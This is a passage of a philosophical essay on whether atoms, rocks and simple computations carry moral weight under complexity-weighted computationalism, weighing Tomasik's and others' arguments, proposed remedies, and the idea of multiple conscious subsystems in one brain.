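All the atoms in the observable universe would therefore outweigh one brain in pain if their mappings were less than 266 bits longer than the brain's, or about 33 letters of plain text. They would outweigh ten billion people in pain only if the extra length were less than 233 bits.

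Complex minds are far beyond this limit, since a contrived mapping for one can take hundreds of thousands of bits. Even if the mapping for an atom took only 1,000 more bits than the mapping for a brain, all the atoms in the universe together would have about 10^-221 of the brain's pain. But a simple computation could be within the limit. Suppose ten two-valued components running for 20 steps could produce a pain. A list of all their values takes 200 bits, so contrived versions of this pain in the universe's atoms would together outweigh a natural one by a factor of at least 2^66.

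Instead of counting each atom once, we could count it again at every moment. If we divide the time since the big bang into Planck times, the shortest intervals with a clear meaning in current physics, the limit rises only to about 468 bits. Counting collections of atoms makes a much bigger difference. There are about 2^(10^80) of them, so if each collection is an object with its own weight, they outnumber anything in the table and complex minds contribute to the sum again. Tomasik also notes that particles may be disturbances in fields that fill all of space, in which case it isn't clear what we should count.

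We can exclude arbitrary collections of atoms by including the directions for finding an object in the length of its mapping, as Finney and Leuenberger do. Specifying which atoms belong to an arbitrary collection takes about one bit per atom, which cancels the advantage of their large number. Single atoms remain a problem, because directions to one atom take about 266 bits and directions to a brain may take hundreds of bits too.

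Directions matter more if the universe lasts forever. Tomasik generously supposes that intelligent beings could go on computing for 10^200 years. He then cites an estimate that random quantum fluctuations in empty space would take 10^(10^(10^56)) years to produce a new big bang. He argues that if these fluctuations have any moral weight at all, they matter vastly more than everything intelligent beings ever do. There would be enough of them to outweigh any difference in length between contrived and natural mappings of a human mind. But it would also take about 10^(10^56) bits to pick out one moment in that period, so if longer directions reduce a mind's weight, the far future no longer dominates. The drawback is that a pain would then count for less merely because its date was hard to describe.

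Tomasik notes that in 2014 the physicist Sean Carroll and his colleagues proposed that these fluctuations don't really happen in empty space that has settled down. He also guesses that the fraction of his mind that a wall contains, under contrived mappings, is about equal to the chance per unit of time that random particles would form his brain. If so, by the time contrived minds in empty space added up to one person, we should expect chance to have produced about one real brain as well.

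### A mapping that ignores the rock

Every object has some weight for every computation c, because a mapping could ignore the object and print the states of c from its own instructions. The shortest program that does this is K(c) bits long, so the weight is at least about 2^-K(c). We can call this minimum the floor.

Finney (2008), in *Re*, a mailing-list message, applies the universal distribution to this kind of case. He once estimated that his two-part program, which generates a universe and then finds an observer in it, might need only tens of thousands of bits to produce one moment of a person's experience. He says a program that used a rock would have to contain the whole pattern of experience, and the raw data of neural activity run to billions of bits, so rocks would contribute essentially nothing.

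A program that ignores the rock could be much shorter than this, because it could simulate the universe and find the brain in the same way. The rock would still have very little of the brain's pain, because the program would have to contain the laws of physics and directions to the brain, which a mapping that starts from a description of the brain doesn't need. If these took 1,000 bits, 10^80 rocks together would have only 10^-221 of the brain's pain. It also seems wrong to attribute this pain to the rock, since the program finds it in a simulation of somebody's brain.

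For simple computations the floor is much higher. Suppose the mapping for the two-bit counter takes 10 bits, and a program that prints the counter's states without reading any switches takes 20. Then 1,024 idle objects together implement the counter as much as one pair of working switches. If the counter had any moral value, the total value would depend mostly on how many objects there were and hardly at all on what they did.

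Almond accepts the floor and thinks we could find any algorithm in a single electron. Tomasik isn't sure, because on the usual definition each state of the computation must have its own physical state. But this requirement hardly lowers the floor, since a rock that keeps changing can serve as a clock, with a new state for each step. Tomasik also disagrees with Almond about minds that no object runs. If the digits of pi are as varied as they look, they encode every brain somewhere, but Tomasik replies on Reducing Suffering that pi doesn't exist "out there" in the world.

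### Crediting only what the object contributes

In the comments on steven0461's post, SilasBarta suggested a remedy in which an object partly implements an algorithm if we can learn something about the algorithm's results by looking at the object. In terms of K, we could compare the shortest program that prints the computation from scratch with the shortest one that prints it with the object's help. If a rock doesn't make the program any shorter, it doesn't implement the computation to any degree.

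Almond had considered this idea in the 1990s and given it up. He objected that we would need a program to find the algorithm in your brain too, and asked whether that would mean you were "not all there". This objection seems weak, because we could give a brain less than full credit and still give it far more than a rock. But the proposal has other problems:

- A printout of a program shortens the description of a computation as much as a computer that runs the program does. Finney accepts a similar result for recordings. He thinks a detailed recording of a brain might contribute vastly more experience than the brain, because a recording lasts longer and so the program needs less precise directions to find it in time.
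- A computer that runs a 1,000-bit program for a century can save us at most about 1,000 bits, however much work it does. Aaronson's test, which counts running time, would give it more credit.
- A simple computation leaves little room for credit. If it takes only 20 bits to print, no object can save more than 20, and a different reference machine could change the figures by more than that.

The remedy also doesn't fully remove the floor. The chance that a random object saves m bits by luck is about 2^-m, and saving m bits multiplies its weight by 2^m. Across a huge number of objects, the lucky ones could restore roughly as much weight as the remedy removed. The restored weight is still negligible for complex minds, but the original problem returns for simple computations.

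### Giving simple computations little or no value

We could instead keep the weights and assign simple computations less value, but that value would have to be extremely small, even when we compare computations within a single brain. Suppose it takes 10 bits to interpret a brain as a two-state machine and 10,000 bits to find the person's mind in it. In Tomasik's formula, the two-state machine then has 2^9,990 times the weight of the mind. The person's pain therefore matters more than the two-state machine only if, before weighting, it has over 10^3,007 times as much value.

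To keep minds ahead, value would have to at least double with each extra bit that a mapping needs, but it can't keep doubling forever. Every object has a weight of about 2^-K(c) for every computation c, so if the value of c were 2^K(c), each of the infinitely many computations would add about one unit to a rock's total, making it infinite. Value would have to rise steeply and then level off, and the formula doesn't determine where.

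A simpler solution is to give no value to any computation that is too simple to produce an experience. This seems reasonable for most computationalists, who think that only certain computations produce experiences. If a two-bit counter contributes zero, so does any number of them. The total then depends on how simple a computation can be and still produce pain. Ordinary matter contributes almost nothing if the simplest such computation takes many thousands of bits to describe, but the total welfare in it might still outweigh ours if a computation as simple as a thermostat's is enough. Tomasik quotes Chalmers's 1996 suggestion that thermostats may have experiences, though something could have experiences without being able to suffer.

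### Caps and cut-offs

We could also change how we add up welfare, for example by setting a limit that the total badness of suffering can approach but never reach. No number of atoms could then count for more than a fixed amount. But if atoms and people share one limit, and the suffering of 10^80 atoms has already brought the total close to it, relieving a person's pain would make almost no difference to the total. We could avoid this by setting a separate limit for each kind of being, but we would have to decide what the kinds are.

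Tomasik divides his effort in a similar way. He thinks it plausible to spend 10% of his resources on suffering that is clearly important, such as that of higher animals, and 25% on insects and other creatures whose sentience is less certain. Another 40% would go to digital minds in the far future, and 25% to the most speculative questions, including fundamental physics. He compares this to Bostrom and Toby Ord's parliamentary model of moral uncertainty, in which different moral views have delegates. The division lets him take "suffering neutrinos and gluons" somewhat seriously without devoting everything to them.

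Another option is to ignore any implementation with less than, say, 2^-100 of the weight given to a brain. This would exclude rocks, but it could also exclude an emulated brain running under eleven layers of software, if each layer added ten bits to the mapping.

### Whether the good and the bad cancel

Even if atoms have some welfare, the good and the bad might balance. Tomasik thinks happiness in physics is about as likely to outweigh suffering as the other way around, because processes that resemble seeking should be about as common as those that resemble avoiding. He is also unsure whether attraction and repulsion differ morally, since any force on a particle might indicate that the particle is "dissatisfied" with its present state.

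If each of 10^80 atoms were independently and equally likely to be slightly well off or slightly badly off, by 10^-70 of a person's welfare, the good and the bad would typically differ by about 10^40 atoms' worth, or 10^-30 of one person's welfare. The atoms could outweigh people only if their welfare tended in one direction.

Tomasik warns against assuming that happiness and suffering balance out. A little more thought might reveal a reason to expect an imbalance, and for people who think suffering matters more than happiness, equal amounts of the two would already be bad on balance. This is a fair reply, but we won't know what to do until someone can say which physical processes are the bad ones.

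### Whether anyone could change the total

Welfare that we can't affect doesn't bear on our choices. Tomasik suggests that if sentience in physics depends on energy, we might be unable to change how much sentience there is, because energy is conserved. We probably couldn't look after atoms one by one either, since whatever looked after an atom would itself consist of many atoms. He speculates that an advanced civilisation might make larger changes. For example, if processes in the sun are more painful than those in asteroids, such a civilisation could speed up the conversion of the sun's matter into heavier elements.

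He also worries that many people would gladly use such powers to make physics larger and livelier, which could increase suffering. He is therefore unsure whether people who prioritise reducing suffering should publicise the issue.

We would have even less influence over the weight that comes from the floor, because it doesn't depend on what an object does. We could change it only by changing the number of objects. On Almond's view even that wouldn't change it, since the computation exists without any object.

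### Small probabilities and large numbers

Someone who is sure that consciousness is all-or-nothing might still assign a tiny probability to atoms being conscious. Tomasik argues that if we multiply this probability by a large enough number of atoms or fluctuations, physics still outweighs larger minds in expected total welfare.

Tomasik raises two objections to this argument himself. One is that the result depends on the unit of value. Suppose we think an atom is equally likely to matter 10^-60 or 10^-90 times as much as a person (these numbers are invented). If we fix a person's value at 1, 10^80 atoms have an expected value of about 5 × 10^19, far more than the 10^10 that the people are worth. If we fix an atom's value at 1 instead, the atoms are worth 10^80 and the people have an expected value of about 5 × 10^99. He thinks there is no objective exchange rate between different moral views,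 so neither unit is the right one.

Tomasik's other objection is that we could invent endless similar arguments, each combining a tiny probability with an enormous stake. They resemble Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward is supposed to be reason enough to believe in God. He thinks we shouldn't take such arguments at face value, but he takes this one more seriously than most because it follows from views about consciousness that he finds plausible for other reasons.

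### Many subjects in one brain

A similar argument about brains could affect practical decisions sooner. A brain may contain many subsystems with their own experiences, which the person can't access or report. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's has about 220 million. If there were one subsystem for every 220 million neurons, a human would have roughly 400 and a chicken would have one. If all of them suffered whenever the whole brain did, relieving a person's pain could be about 400 times as important as relieving a similar pain in a chicken.

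The hypothesis can matter even if we think it is unlikely. It requires that some parts of a brain would be conscious by themselves, and that they remain conscious as parts of a larger conscious system. If we give each claim a 20% chance, there is a 4% chance of 400 subjects and a 96% chance of one, so the expected number is about 17. If subsystems had only 10,000 neurons, still more than some insects have, a human brain would contain 8.6 million of them. Even if we gave each claim only a 5% chance, and gave another 5% chance to such small subsystems being conscious, the expected number would be about 1,076.

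This doesn't necessarily favour helping humans. A chicken's brain would also have conscious subsystems, about 1/400 as many as a human brain. If the same money could relieve similar pain in either one person or 1,000 chickens, the chickens would have more of these subsystems in total. And the easier it is for a small group of neurons to be conscious, the more likely ants and mites are to be conscious. Someone who took the hypothesis seriously might have to give priority to the smallest animals.

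Functionalism also gives the hypothesis little support, because the number of neurons in a group doesn't determine what role its states play. A fruit fly has about 200,000 neurons, and a human brain has about 430,000 times as many. But we have no reason to think that any group of 200,000 neurons in a human brain is organised like a fly's brain. Evolution shaped the fly's brain to keep a fly alive, and the parts of a human brain to contribute to the behaviour of a whole person. The extra neurons probably allow finer distinctions and combine more information, rather than repeat the same function thousands of times.

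Finally, the probabilities in these calculations are little more than guesses, and small changes in them greatly affect the result. One could equally well propose that small brains feel pain more intensely because they have fewer ways to dampen it, and the calculation would then favour small animals. It makes little sense to redirect all our help whenever somebody thinks of a new hypothesis. Until we can test these ideas, it seems better to limit how much of our effort depends on them, as Tomasik does with fundamental physics.
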